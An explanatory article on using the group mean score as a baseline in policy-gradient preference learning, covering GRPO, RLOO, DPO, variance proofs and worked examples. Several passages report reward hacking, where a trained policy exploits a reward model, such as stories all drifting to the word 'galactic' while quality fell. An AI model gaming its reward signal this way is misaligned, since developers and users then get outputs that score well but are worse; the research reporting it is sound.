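# The group mean score as a baseline in preference learning

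## Responses, quality scores and the training signal

Preference learning trains a model on judgements about which of its outputs are better, rather than on a single correct output to copy. Developers of large language models use it late in training, once the model can already write fluently. In one common version, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, a scoring system scores each response for quality, and a training step makes the better responses more likely and the worse ones less likely. Before this step, the developers subtract the group's average from each score. A score of 8 becomes +1 if the group averages 7, but −1 if the group averages 9, in which case training makes the response less likely.

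The average serves here as a baseline, a number subtracted from a score before the score affects the model. Subtracting it loses less information than it might appear to, because an 8 by itself often means less than it seems to, partly because of where the scores come from.

### One prompt, four responses

A language model gives a probability to every possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning behind this method, such a distribution over possible actions is called a policy. Here the policy is the language model in training. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Each response has a log-probability gradient, written g, which is the direction of change in the model's parameters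 that raises the response's log-probability fastest. A small step along g makes the response more likely, and a small step against g makes it less likely.

The training rule multiplies g by a number. In *Lecture 4* of a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Lambert likewise describes the policy gradient as finding the direction that makes each token more likely, then scaling it by how good the result was.

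For example, given a prompt that asks why the sky is blue, the policy samples four responses. These form a group of size G = 4, and each receives a quality score S.

| Response | Quality score S | Centred score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct and clear | 9 | +2 |
| 2. Correct, a little long | 8 | +1 |
| 3. Correct, a little dry | 8 | +1 |
| 4. Claims the sky reflects the ocean | 3 | −4 |

The scores add up to 28, so the group mean is 7, and the last column is each score minus 7. That difference is the centred score. Papers in the field usually write "reward" for the quality score and "advantage" for the centred score. Apart from a step size, the update for this group is

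2g₁ + g₂ + g₃ − 4g₄

The first three responses become more likely and the fourth becomes less likely, with the hardest push of all. With absolute scores, meaning the quality scores as they come, the update would be

9g₁ + 8g₂ + 8g₃ + 3g₄

and the ocean answer would get a push upwards along with the rest. This is not as hopeless as it looks. Responses compete for a fixed total of probability, so a weak push up can still end in a loss, and over many samples the two updates point the same way on average. But a training step has only a handful of samples for each prompt, and on these four the two rules give the bad answer opposite treatment.

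Every token of a response usually carries the same centred score, as in *OpenSearch-VL* (2026), a recipe for training agents that search the web. If the ocean answer opens with two accurate sentences about sunlight, training makes them less likely, applying the same factor of −4 to them as to the mistake that follows.

A response's weight also depends on the other scores in its group, which is how *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) explains the term "group-relative". Suppose the fourth response had scored 7 instead of 3. The mean would rise to 8 and the centred scores would become +1, 0, 0 and −1. The two responses that scored 8 would then have no effect on the model, though they had not changed. If all four responses score 8, they form a uniform group, in which every centred score is zero and the prompt has no effect on the model.

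### Where the scores come from

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) lists three sources of scores: a checking program, a language model judge and a reward model. The program, the simplest of the three, compares a mathematical answer with the known one or runs code against its tests, and typically returns 1 or 0. The judge grades the response against a written rubric. The reward model is a neural network trained on a large set of human choices between pairs of responses. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number.

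The Chinese company Z.ai combines rules, reward models and AI judges in the general stage of training its language model GLM-5, and *GLM-5* (2026) explains why. Rules are precise, but they cover only what a rule can express. Reward models give steady scores and train efficiently, but the policy can learn to exploit superficial patterns in what they score highly. AI judges resist that exploitation better, but their scores vary more.

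In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek kept rule-based checkers for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it replaced the conventional reward model with a judge that scores responses using rubrics. The model being trained also serves as the judge, and it is trained to judge and answer together. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small set of human annotations.

Baldo and colleagues defend using a reward model for work such as clinical counselling and fiction because a rubric covers only what its writers thought to include. Their own experiments also show that a reward model's score can drift far from quality. When they trained a policy for 200 steps on the reward model alone, the reward model's score in counselling kept rising while the result on an outside benchmark fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37. In creative writing, almost every story at the end of training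 contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Subtracting the group mean does not prevent this, because a "galactic" story that scores above the group mean still has a positive centred score, which trains the policy to write more stories like it.

### What comparisons leave open

The case against absolute scores is clearest in how developers train the reward model. They rarely ask people to score responses. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may have no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two responses is better. So the data consist of choices between pairs, which then have to be converted into scores.

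The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score and that the probability of a rater preferring response A to response B is

P(A over B) = σ(S(A) − S(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, a large positive gap gives nearly 100%, and a large negative gap gives nearly 0%. If the scores in the running example are Bradley–Terry scores, a rater would prefer the response scored 9 to one scored 8 about 73% of the time, and to the one scored 3 about 99.8% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

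Only the gap appears in the formula. Add a constant c to every score for one prompt, and the gap is

(S(A) + c) − (S(B) + c) = S(A) − S(B)

so every predicted preference stays exactly as it was. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, and no quantity of comparisons within prompts will reveal it. Zhao states this as a proposition and draws the consequence that the zero level of a reward model is arbitrary for each prompt. (The size of the gaps is another matter. Doubling all the scores would turn that 73% into 88%, and the raters' choices can tell those two apart.)

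A second reward model, trained on the same comparisons, could give the four responses −1, −2, −2 and −7. Every score is 10 lower than before, but the gaps are the same, so the second model fits the raters' choices exactly as well as the first. If the policy is trained on absolute scores, the first model pushes the probabilities of all four responses up and the second pushes them all down, and a developer can't tell from the raters' choices which is right. Centring the scores removes this problem, because the second group's mean is −3, and subtracting it gives +2, +1, +1 and −4, the same as for the first model.

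The same thing can happen between prompts within a single reward model. A recipe that scores 9 and a legal answer that scores 3 may be equally good if the zero points for the two prompts are six points apart. In practice the offsets probably vary less than the algebra allows, since one network scores every prompt and its scores tend to vary smoothly, but the comparisons don't fix them. Some developers shift the finished reward model so that its average score over a whole dataset is zero, but applying the same shift to every prompt cannot remove offsets that differ between prompts.

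The arbitrary zero also causes problems outside policy training. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) deals with combining several reward models, for instance by taking the lowest score that any of them gives. If each model has its own zero for each prompt, the lowest score may only reflect which model's scores are shifted lowest. The paper's remedy is to add a term to the reward model's training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. For a prompt with a single pair and a gap of 6, that puts the scores at about +3 and −3. This is a kind of centring, with zero halfway between the two responses that the rater saw. The scores still cannot show whether the rater was choosing between two excellent responses or two poor ones.

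Centring a group's scores preserves the gaps between them, which are what the comparisons determine. A centred score is the average gap between a response and all the members of its group, itself included. For the ocean answer the gaps are −6, −5, −5 and 0, and their average is −4. A constant added to every score cancels in each gap, so it doesn't affect the average. *OpenSearch-VL* makes a similar point, that scores relative to a group suit reward models trained on comparisons.

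This first reason to doubt absolute scores does not apply to every source of scores. When a checker returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, each score means the same thing on every prompt. The argument for centring a checker's scores therefore rests mainly on how noisy the training signal is without it. AI judges fall somewhere in between. A rubric gives them a fixed scale but does not guarantee that they apply it consistently. Baldo and colleagues cite evidence that psychiatrists agree poorly when they rate model responses with a shared, calibrated rubric, and a language model may likewise mark some prompts more severely than others.

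### Multiplying the gradient or sorting the responses

Centring appears in two families of training methods, and the score is used differently in each. In policy gradient methods, the score multiplies the gradient, as in 2g₁ + g₂ + g₃ − 4g₄. The best-known of these methods to use the group mean is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from 2024. Earlier methods typically trained a second network to predict the score a prompt would earn and used the prediction as the baseline. GRPO drops that network and uses the group mean instead. In its original form, it also divides each centred score by the group's standard deviation, a measure of the scores' spread.

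GRPO and its variants are in current use. The GLM-5 developers use groups of 32 responses to train their model's reasoning, and they divide by the standard deviation. DeepSeek uses GRPO to train the specialist models behind DeepSeek-V4, then merges more than ten of them by training one final model to match their output probabilities on responses that the final model generates. Baldo and colleagues use groups of 16, with 32 prompts in each step, and leave out the division. *Do the Details Help the Whole?* (2026), a study of models that infer what groups of people in a scene intend to do, also leaves it out. It uses groups of eight responses and discards any group whose responses all get the same score.

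The group's purpose is to provide a point of comparison, as the last stage of GLM-5's training illustrates. In that stage, the model learns from earlier versions of itself, which act as teachers, and the training signal for each token is the gap between the teacher's log-probability and the model's own. Because this signal already contains a comparison, the developers cut the group size to one.

The second family consists of contrastive losses, which raise preferred responses relative to rejected ones. The standard example is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which takes a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response. Zhao shows that each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The strength of the update depends on how well the policy already separates the two compared with a reference policy, a fixed model that the trained policy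 should stay close to. If a developer pairs response 1 with response 4 from the running example, the update is a positive multiple of g₁ − g₄. The scores of 9 and 3 only determine which response is preferred, so a pair with scores of 9 and 8 would produce an update of the same form.

The group mean can be used to do this sorting for a whole group at once, with scores of 9, 8 and 8 on the preferred side and 3 on the rejected side. Weighting each response in the loss by its distance from the mean can also restore some of the information that sorting discards.

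The two families overlap more than their different formulas would lead a reader to expect. Mroueh showed in 2025 that GRPO with pass-or-fail scores is equivalent to a contrastive loss whose weights change with the policy's success rate. If a quarter of the responses to a prompt pass, each passing response gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) builds on this derivation.

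## Why subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged

For the four answers about the sky, absolute scores make the ocean answer more likely and centred scores make it less likely, but the expected update is exactly the same for both. The short proof starts with the quantity that developers want training to increase.

### The average score and its gradient

Take a single prompt. The policy gives each possible response y a probability π(y), which depends on the model's parameters, and each response has a quality score S(y). The average score over everything the policy might write is

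J = Σ π(y) S(y)

where the sum runs over all possible responses. The gradient ∇J is the direction in which J rises fastest. Only the probabilities depend on the parameters, so

∇J = Σ S(y) ∇π(y)

No computer can add up this sum, because there are far too many possible responses. Sampling can estimate it, but only if each term contains the factor π(y), since that is how often the policy writes y. The derivative of a logarithm supplies the missing factor: ∇ log π(y) = ∇π(y) / π(y). The left-hand side is the log-probability gradient g, so ∇π(y) equals π(y) g(y), and

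∇J = Σ π(y) S(y) g(y) = E[S g]

Here E is the average over responses sampled from the policy. The product of a single response's score and its g is therefore an unbiased estimate of ∇J, meaning that it is right on average. Ronald Williams published the resulting algorithm in 1992 as REINFORCE. It samples a response, scores it, multiplies g by the score and takes a small step in that direction. The method doesn't need the derivative of the score, so S can come from a program that runs code or from a person's opinion.

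The derivation treats each response's score as fixed. If the policy is also the judge, as in DeepSeek-V4, changing the parameters also changes the scores, and E[S g] leaves out the effect of those score changes on J. Leaving it out is probably desirable, because the model could otherwise raise its average score by judging more leniently.

### Why the baseline cancels

Replace S with S − b, where b is some number. The average update becomes E[S g] − E[b g], so b has no effect on the average if E[b g] is zero. Weaver and Tao (2013), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard proof:

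E[b g] = b Σ π(y) · ∇π(y) / π(y) = b Σ ∇π(y) = b ∇ Σ π(y) = b ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all responses add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. Any change in the parameters that makes some responses more likely must make others less likely by the same total amount, so the changes sum to zero.

This also explains the gap between the two updates for the sky question. They differ by 7(g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄), which weights all four sampled responses equally. Such a term averages to zero over the policy's possible responses, but with four samples it usually doesn't cancel, so it adds noise unrelated to which answers were better.

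The proof relies on two assumptions, one of which is that the responses come from the current policy. The probability π(y) of sampling a response then cancels the π(y) in the denominator of g. If the responses come from an older policy, the two probabilities differ, and subtracting a baseline can change the average update.

The other assumption is that b does not depend on the response whose gradient it multiplies, which allows b to move outside the sum. If b were the response's own score, S − b would always be zero and the policy would never learn. A group mean includes a fraction of the response's own score, so it mildly violates this assumption. A baseline may, however, depend on the prompt or on how far training has progressed. Even subtracting 1,000 from every score would leave the average update unchanged, although the individual updates would be useless.

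### Two responses and one parameter

For example, suppose a policy can write only two responses, A with a score of 9 and B with a score of 8. Its one parameter θ is the log-odds of writing A, so it writes A with probability p = σ(θ), where σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to θ is g = 1 − p for A and g = −p for B. The average score is 9p + 8(1 − p) = 8 + p, and its true gradient is p(1 − p).

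At p = 0.5, the true gradient is 0.25. With absolute scores, sampling A gives 9 × 0.5 = +4.5 and sampling B gives 8 × (−0.5) = −4.0. Their average equals the true gradient, but each sample is at least 16 times too large in magnitude, and half of the samples have the wrong sign. Subtracting the mean score of 8.5 gives 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.25 for A and (−0.5) × (−0.5) = +0.25 for B, so a single sample of either response gives the exact gradient.

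The mean matches the best baseline only when the policy is equally likely to write A or not. If the policy has learned to write A 90% of the time, the true gradient is 0.09 and the mean score is 8.9.

| Baseline | Update if the policy writes A (90%) | Update if it writes B (10%) | Average update | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.90 | −7.20 | 0.09 | 5.9 |
| Mean, 8.9 | +0.01 | +0.81 | 0.09 | 0.058 |
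| 8.1 | +0.09 | +0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

Variance is the average squared distance of a sample from the average, and it determines how many samples a usable estimate needs. With absolute scores, a developer would have to average 729 responses to bring the typical error (the standard error) down to the size of the gradient. With the mean as the baseline, about seven are enough, and a baseline of 8.1 removes the noise completely.

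### The baseline with the least variance

The number 8.1 comes from a general formula. The variance of the update (S − b)g is its average squared length minus the squared length of its average:

Var = E[(S − b)² |g|²] − |∇J|²

The last term does not contain b, because the baseline leaves the average alone. Only the first term matters, and multiplying it out gives a quadratic in b:

E[S² |g|²] − 2b E[S |g|²] + b² E[|g|²]

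Its derivative with respect to b is zero at

b* = E[S |g|²] / E[|g|²]

This is an average of the scores in which each response is weighted by its probability times |g|², the squared length of its gradient. In the example, |g|² is 0.01 for A and 0.81 for B. Multiplying by the probabilities gives weights of 0.009 for A and 0.081 for B, so B counts nine times as much and b* is close to B's score. Rare responses generally have longer gradients than common ones, so a baseline far from their scores adds more variance to the gradient estimate.

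The mean score equals b*, the baseline that minimizes variance, only when scores and squared gradient lengths are uncorrelated. As a policy improves, its common responses tend to be good, and their gradients are short. The correlation is then negative, and b* lies below the mean. Using a baseline that differs from b* by d adds d² E[|g|²] to the variance.

Subtracting the mean can therefore make the noise worse. If the two-response policy stays at p = 0.9 but a checker gives A a 1 and B a 0, b* is 0.1, which is much nearer to zero than to the mean of 0.9. The variance is 0.0009 with absolute scores and 0.0576 with centred scores, which is 64 times as much. At p = 0.1, centring reduces the variance, but only modestly, from 0.073 to 0.058. A real language model has many ways of passing and failing, so the link between a response's score and the length of its gradient should be far looser than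 in this toy example. Still, the usual statement that the mean reduces variance describes a tendency, and pass-or-fail scores on easy prompts are a plausible place to find exceptions.

Researchers adopted the mean before anyone had worked this out. Weaver and Tao (2001) trace the idea to Richard Sutton, who in 1984 tested learning rules that compare each reward with a reference level. Sutton proposed the average reward as the reference and argued that it should speed up learning, but gave no mathematical reason for choosing it. Williams proved that a baseline introduces no bias, and in 1992 he reported finding "no basis for choosing among various choices of reinforcement baseline". Peter Dayan had provided one two years earlier, for a learner with two possible actions. He worked out the variance and found that the best baseline weights each action's reward by the probability of the *other*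 action. For the example above, that is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 9 = 8.1. Dayan's baseline outperformed the average reward in his experiments.

Researchers took time to recognize that subtracting a baseline does not bias the gradient. In a 1998 paper, Marbach and Tsitsiklis used the average reward as the baseline and claimed that any other choice would bias the gradient in proportion to its distance from the average. Weaver and Tao point out that the constant of proportionality is a sum of terms that all equal zero, so other choices add no bias.

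Their theorem supports using the average reward as the baseline in one setting, where a learner acts indefinitely and receives a reward after every action. A discount factor between 0 and 1 reduces the credit an action gets for later rewards. As this factor approaches 1, the best constant baseline approaches the long-run average reward. An action's credit then comes mostly from rewards far in the future, which have little to do with that action, so weighting by |g|² no longer makes a difference. In a small simulated system with three states, they made 300 gradient estimates for each combination of baseline and discount factor. The best baseline was about 0.6 times the average reward at a discount factor of 0.4, and very close to the average at 0.99.

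If a language model writes one response, gets one score for it, and the whole response counts as a single action, this is the immediate-reward problem that Dayan analysed, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer the mean. The mean's advantage is that it takes almost no computation. Finding |g|² for each response requires a separate backward pass through the network, which is too much computation for large models.

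Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, get round the expense with an approximation. For each token, they replace the squared gradient length with

1 − 2π(token) + Σ π(v)²

where π(token) is the probability the policy gave to the token it wrote and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The model computes these probabilities anyway. The value is near zero for a token the policy was sure of and large for an improbable one. If A and B were single tokens, it would come to 0.02 and 1.62. That is the same ratio of 1 to 81 as the true squared lengths, so the approximation would recover 8.1 exactly.

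They also give each token position its own baseline. At position t, each response's score is weighted by the sum of these values over its first t tokens. The centred score can therefore change within a response, which the group mean doesn't allow. This change reflects how uncertain the policy was as it generated the response, but not which tokens contain a mistake. The exact solution is intractable for a large model, so the formula also depends on simplifying assumptions, such as that gradients at different positions in a response point in similar directions.

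Li and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems with groups of 16, and compared the highest scores each method reached during training. On the 2025 edition of the AIME, a competition for secondary-school students, GRPO reached 25.3%, a version of b* with one baseline per response reached 30.1%, and the token version reached 30.3%. On the 2024 edition, GRPO reached 31.4%, the per-response version 33.1% and the token version 37.3%. They attribute the gains to stability, because runs with the group mean learned for hundreds of steps and then collapsed as their gradients suddenly grew. If GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, the comparison with it doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline, but RLOO, a method that subtracts an average of other responses' scores, did slightly worse than GRPO on both competitions. Variance evidently matters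 in training language models, and subtracting the plain mean doesn't remove all of it.

### What a baseline does over many steps

The proof that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged covers only one step from one policy. Training takes thousands of steps, and each step affects which responses the policy generates next. Two baselines with the same average update can therefore produce different final policies.

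For example, the two-response policy can start at θ = 0, where p = 0.5, and take one gradient step with step size 0.5. With absolute scores, sampling A moves θ to +2.25 and sampling B moves it to −2.0. With centred scores, either sample moves θ to +0.125. The average θ is 0.125 in both cases, consistent with the proof. But with absolute scores, the policy now writes the worse response 88% of the time in half of all training runs, whereas with centred scores it writes the better response 53% of the time in every run.

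Variance explains part of this. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) separated variance from the other effect by comparing the baselines b* + ε and b* − ε. Variance grows equally on both sides of b*, so the two baselines produce equally noisy updates, and any difference in how training turns out must have another cause.

They tested this on a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of a few options and sees its score, much like a policy with one prompt and a handful of possible responses. The three options scored 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy started out strongly favouring the worst. With the baseline half a point above b*, all 15 runs ended at the best option. With the baseline half a point below b*, the policy quickly settled on a single option, which in some runs was the one that scored 0.7. Some runs with b* itself also ended at the 0.7 option.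 With its true mean score as the baseline, the policy reached the best option, though sometimes slowly.

The sign of S − b explains the difference. When the baseline is low, S − b is positive for almost any response, so whatever the policy samples becomes more likely, good or bad, and the policy then samples it again. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. When the baseline is high, most sampled responses become less likely, so the policy keeps trying alternatives but progresses more slowly. They prove that in some three-option problems, the minimum-variance baseline has a positive probability of leaving the policy permanently at a worse option, while a higher-variance baseline reaches the best one with certainty. The higher-variance baseline lies between the best and second-best scores, so every update favours the best option, whichever option is sampled. In the sky example,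 such a baseline would be 8.5, but a developer would need to know the top two scores in advance to choose it.

A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, but when training uses absolute scores, the choice of zero affects more than noise. If a model scores responses A and B at 9 and 8, sampling either one makes it more likely, so training tends to commit to whichever response it samples. An equally valid model that scores them at −1 and −2 has the opposite effect, because sampling either response makes it less likely.

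It is less clear how much of this carries over to language models. The proofs concern natural policy gradient, a variant of REINFORCE that corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the policy. In these small problems, the correction amounts to dividing each update by the probability of the sampled option, so rare options cause very large updates. In a problem with two options scoring 1 and 0 and a baseline fixed at −1, between 5% and 22% of runs ended at the worse option, and failures were more common at larger step sizes. Chung and colleagues prove that the ordinary gradient eventually reaches the better option on the same problem, but in their experiments a negative baseline could still keep the policy near the worse one for a long time. They also saw the pattern in a simulated maze of four rooms with three goals of different value. A baseline one point below b* produced a policy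 that reached no goal, while policies trained with higher baselines earned more but did not fully settle on the best route.

The mean is a better baseline than the variance formula suggests. Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* that natural policy gradient is certain to reach the best option when the baseline is the policy's true mean score. Without a baseline, and with positive scores, it has some chance of settling on a worse option forever. The variance of the updates is unbounded in both cases, so lower variance can't explain the difference.

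They attribute this to the mean changing with the policy. Suppose a policy answers the sky question with a response scoring 3 nine times out of ten and with one scoring 8 the rest of the time. The mean is 3.5, so the better response has a centred score of +4.5. Once the proportions have reversed, the mean is 7.5 and the same response has a centred score of only +0.5. The response is therefore reinforced less as it becomes more common, which makes it easier for the policy to find one that scores 9. With absolute scores, the response's gradient is multiplied by 8 throughout.

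Mei and colleagues analyze what happens if the learner samples the same option every time. Without a baseline, the total probability of all other options shrinks exponentially. The sum of this probability over all steps is then finite, so the learner may never try another option. With the mean as the baseline, the probability shrinks no faster than 1/t after t steps, so its sum is infinite and the learner is certain to try another option eventually.

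The policy can take a long time to escape a suboptimal option. In one of the paper's simulations, with 20 options and very noisy scores, the policy started with a probability of 88% on the second-best option, which scored about 0.95 on average against 0.97 for the best, and took about 8 million steps to escape. The theorem also assumes that the learner subtracts its exact mean score. When the scores are noisy, the proof uses step sizes that depend on the options' true average scores, which a developer would not know. The paper leaves open what happens with an estimated baseline, such as the mean of 16 sampled responses.

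In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) tested how far a baseline helps in practice. They trained small networks with REINFORCE to bid in simulated auctions against a rival who always bids 5. A policy that loses every auction spends and earns nothing, so its reward is zero. Without a baseline, its updates are also zero and it stops learning. The researchers ran each setting three times, with and without a baseline, using a second network trained to predict the reward as the baseline.

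In one network design, the baseline made no visible difference. At the lowest learning rate, all three runs improved briefly and then collapsed to almost no reward, with or without it. In a design with a smoother output, the baseline helped noticeably at a learning rate of 0.00001, where rewards mostly stayed high with it but kept dropping without it. At ten times that rate, every run failed in both conditions. When the researchers instead held the size of each update roughly constant, all the runs in the first design kept a high reward, with or without a baseline. Three runs per setting in one artificial auction is limited evidence, but it fits the theory. A baseline helps when large, erratic updates are the problem, and limiting the size of the updates directly can provide much of the same benefit.

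The neutrality proof also explains the failures. A policy that only ever loses has S = 0 for every bid it samples, so E[S g] is zero, and subtracting a baseline leaves it at zero. With a positive baseline, each losing bid becomes a little less likely when the policy samples it, but these updates cancel on average. Kumar and colleagues likewise conclude that the updates give the policy no systematic direction back towards winning bids.

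## The group's own mean as the baseline

A developer does not know the policy's true mean score for a prompt, but can estimate it from the scores of the responses already sampled. The neutrality proof does not quite cover this estimate, because it includes each response's own score. In the sky example, the ocean answer's score of 3 lowers the group mean to 7, while the other three answers average 8.33. The ocean answer therefore gets a centred score of −4 instead of −5.33.

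### The effect of including a response's own score

Let M be the group mean. Averaged over the group, the update is

(1/G) Σ (Sᵢ − M) gᵢ

The scores by themselves contribute ∇J on average, as in REINFORCE. The baseline takes away the average of M gᵢ, and M contains a fraction 1/G of every score in the group. For any other response j, the score Sⱼ is independent of gᵢ, and gᵢ averages to zero, so E[Sⱼ gᵢ] = 0. That leaves the response's own score, which contributes E[Sᵢ gᵢ]/G = ∇J/G. The expected update is therefore

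∇J − ∇J/G = ((G − 1)/G) ∇J

The expected gradient points in the right direction but is slightly too short. Its length is 3/4 of the correct value for a group of four and 15/16 for a group of 16. *Dr. Kernel* (2026), a paper on training models to write programs for graphics processors, derives the same factor and removes it with the leave-one-out mean, the average score of the other G − 1 responses.

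The two baselines are in fact closer than this average suggests, because the same factor relates them in every single group. Write Lᵢ for the leave-one-out mean of response i. The scores add up to G × M, which equals Sᵢ + (G − 1)Lᵢ, so

Sᵢ − M = Sᵢ − (Sᵢ + (G − 1)Lᵢ)/G = ((G − 1)/G)(Sᵢ − Lᵢ)

For the four answers about the sky:

| Response | Score | Mean of the other three | Score minus that mean | Centred score |
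|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6.33 | +2.67 | +2 |
| 2 | 8 | 6.67 | +1.33 | +1 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.67 | +1.33 | +1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8.33 | −5.33 | −4 |

Each leave-one-out deviation is 4/3 of the centred score. This factor is the same for every response, so the two updates point in the same direction and differ only in length. Statisticians make the same correction when they divide a sample variance by n − 1 instead of n. It applies here because g averages to zero, which makes ∇J the covariance between a response's score and its g, and dividing a sample covariance by G instead of G − 1 makes it too small on average.

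The constant makes no difference in most training runs. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) absorbs it into the learning rate. If the method also divides by the standard deviation, the constant cancels. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) proves that standardizing the leave-one-out deviations gives exactly GRPO's values.

The constant factor can matter when group sizes differ. If a task takes several attempts and most of the 16 runs finish early, a later attempt might have a group of only four. Its factor is then 3/4, compared with 15/16 for the first attempt, so it gets 20% less weight for no good reason. The factor also affects the balance between the scores and any other term in the loss. With a group of two, using the group mean halves the effect of the scores relative to a separate penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

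### RLOO and GRPO

The leave-one-out mean came first, in work outside language modelling. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, trained a network to find short routes through 20 points, a small version of the travelling salesman problem. They sampled several routes for each map and used the average length of the others as the baseline for each route. The alternatives took one route per map and compared it with an average over the whole batch, or with a route the network built greedily. Kool and colleagues report that sampling several routes reached the same performance with less data. It also saved computation, because the part of the network that processes the map runs only once for all the routes.

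They also tried sampling without replacement, so that no route came up twice. This improved performance further, but the samples are no longer independent, so the estimator needs correction weights to stay unbiased. The basic formula is a few years older. In *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Distributions by Sampling Without Replacement* (2020), Kool, van Hoof and Welling cite Mnih and Rezende (2016) for it.

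In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues applied the method, called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), to language models trained on human preferences. RLOO uses the centred update but subtracts the leave-one-out mean instead of the group mean.

Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in the same year, with groups of 64, but started from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a 2017 method that was then the usual choice for this kind of training. PPO uses a value network to predict, at each token, how much reward is still to come. Lambert estimates that for a policy with 7 billion parameters, each network takes about 14 GB of memory. PPO needs four networks (the policy, the value network, the reference policy and the reward model), so it uses about 56 GB before storing any gradients. A value network that predicts poorly at first can also make early training chaotic, so developers often copy it from the reward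 model or train it for a while before they let the policy change.

Dropping the value network makes GRPO less precise than PPO within a response, because GRPO gives every token the same advantage while PPO can give each token its own. GRPO keeps most of the rest of PPO, as the formula in *DAPO* (2025) shows. After centring the scores, the algorithm may take several gradient steps on the same responses. The policy changes during these steps, so each token's term includes the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the policy generated it. Once this ratio has risen too far for a positive centred score, or fallen too far for a negative one, the token stops contributing to the gradient. On the first step every ratio is 1, so the update is the plain centred one, except that it divides by the standard deviation and averages over each response's tokens.

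Both algorithms also penalize the policy for diverging from the reference policy, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that they apply the penalty at different points. RLOO subtracts it from the score before computing the baseline, so a response gains if it diverged less than the rest of its group. GRPO adds the penalty to the loss as a separate term, so subtracting the group mean doesn't affect it.

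*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book, tells readers who switch from GRPO to RLOO to expect something "slightly cleaner, not different in kind". Even that may overstate the effect of the leave-one-out mean. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) concludes that Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the division by the standard deviation, is practically equivalent to RLOO. Leaving out a response's own score almost certainly doesn't explain why RLOO did slightly worse than GRPO in the experiments by Li and colleagues. The division, the limits on the ratio and chance are all more likely explanations.

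### The update as a sum over pairs

Like a centred score, the whole update can be written in terms of gaps between responses:

(1/G) Σ (Sᵢ − M) gᵢ = (1/(2G²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ (Sᵢ − Sⱼ)(gᵢ − gⱼ)

To check this, multiply out the product on the right:

Sᵢ gᵢ − Sᵢ gⱼ − Sⱼ gᵢ + Sⱼ gⱼ

When summed over all i and j, the first and last terms each equal G Σ Sᵢ gᵢ, and the two middle terms each equal −(Σ Sᵢ)(Σ gᵢ) = −G M Σ gᵢ. The total is 2G Σ (Sᵢ − M) gᵢ, and dividing by 2G² gives the left-hand side. The double sum counts every pair twice, so counting each pair once changes the factor to 1/G².

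The sky example has six pairs:

| Pair | Score gap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | g₁ − g₂ |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | g₁ − g₃ |
| 1 and 4 | 6 | 6(g₁ − g₄) |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | none |
| 2 and 4 | 5 | 5(g₂ − g₄) |
| 3 and 4 | 5 | 5(g₃ − g₄) |

Each pair makes its better response more likely and its worse one less likely, in proportion to the gap between their scores. The pairs' updates add up to 8g₁ + 4g₂ + 4g₃ − 16g₄, which is four times the familiar 2g₁ + g₂ + g₃ − 4g₄. Comparisons with the ocean answer account for 16 of the 18 points of gap, so the update mostly corrects that one mistake.

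The centred update uses only differences between gradients, so any gradient that two responses share cancels. If all four answers open with the same five words, the gradient for those words is identical in all four, and the update acts only from the point where the answers diverge. The update with absolute scores would multiply the gradient for the shared opening by 28, the sum of the scores, even though the scores provide no information about that opening. GRPO averages over tokens, so the cancellation is inexact when the responses have different lengths. The cancellation also reduces an earlier problem, since the accurate sentences at the start of the ocean answer lose probability only to the extent that the better answers don't open the same way.

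With two responses, one pair remains:

¼ (S₁ − S₂)(g₁ − g₂)

Each response's leave-one-out mean is now the other response's score. This baseline is noisy, but it is independent of the response being scored, so the expected update still points along ∇J.

### Is GRPO secretly DPO?

DPO also learns from g₁ − g₂, so the resemblance is hard to miss. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, its update is

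β σ(r(y⁻) − r(y⁺)) (g⁺ − g⁻), where r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

Here π_ref is the reference policy, and β sets how strongly the loss ties the policy to it. For any one pair, DPO and a centred group of two push the policy in the same direction, but the coefficient on the gradient differs and depends on different quantities in each method.

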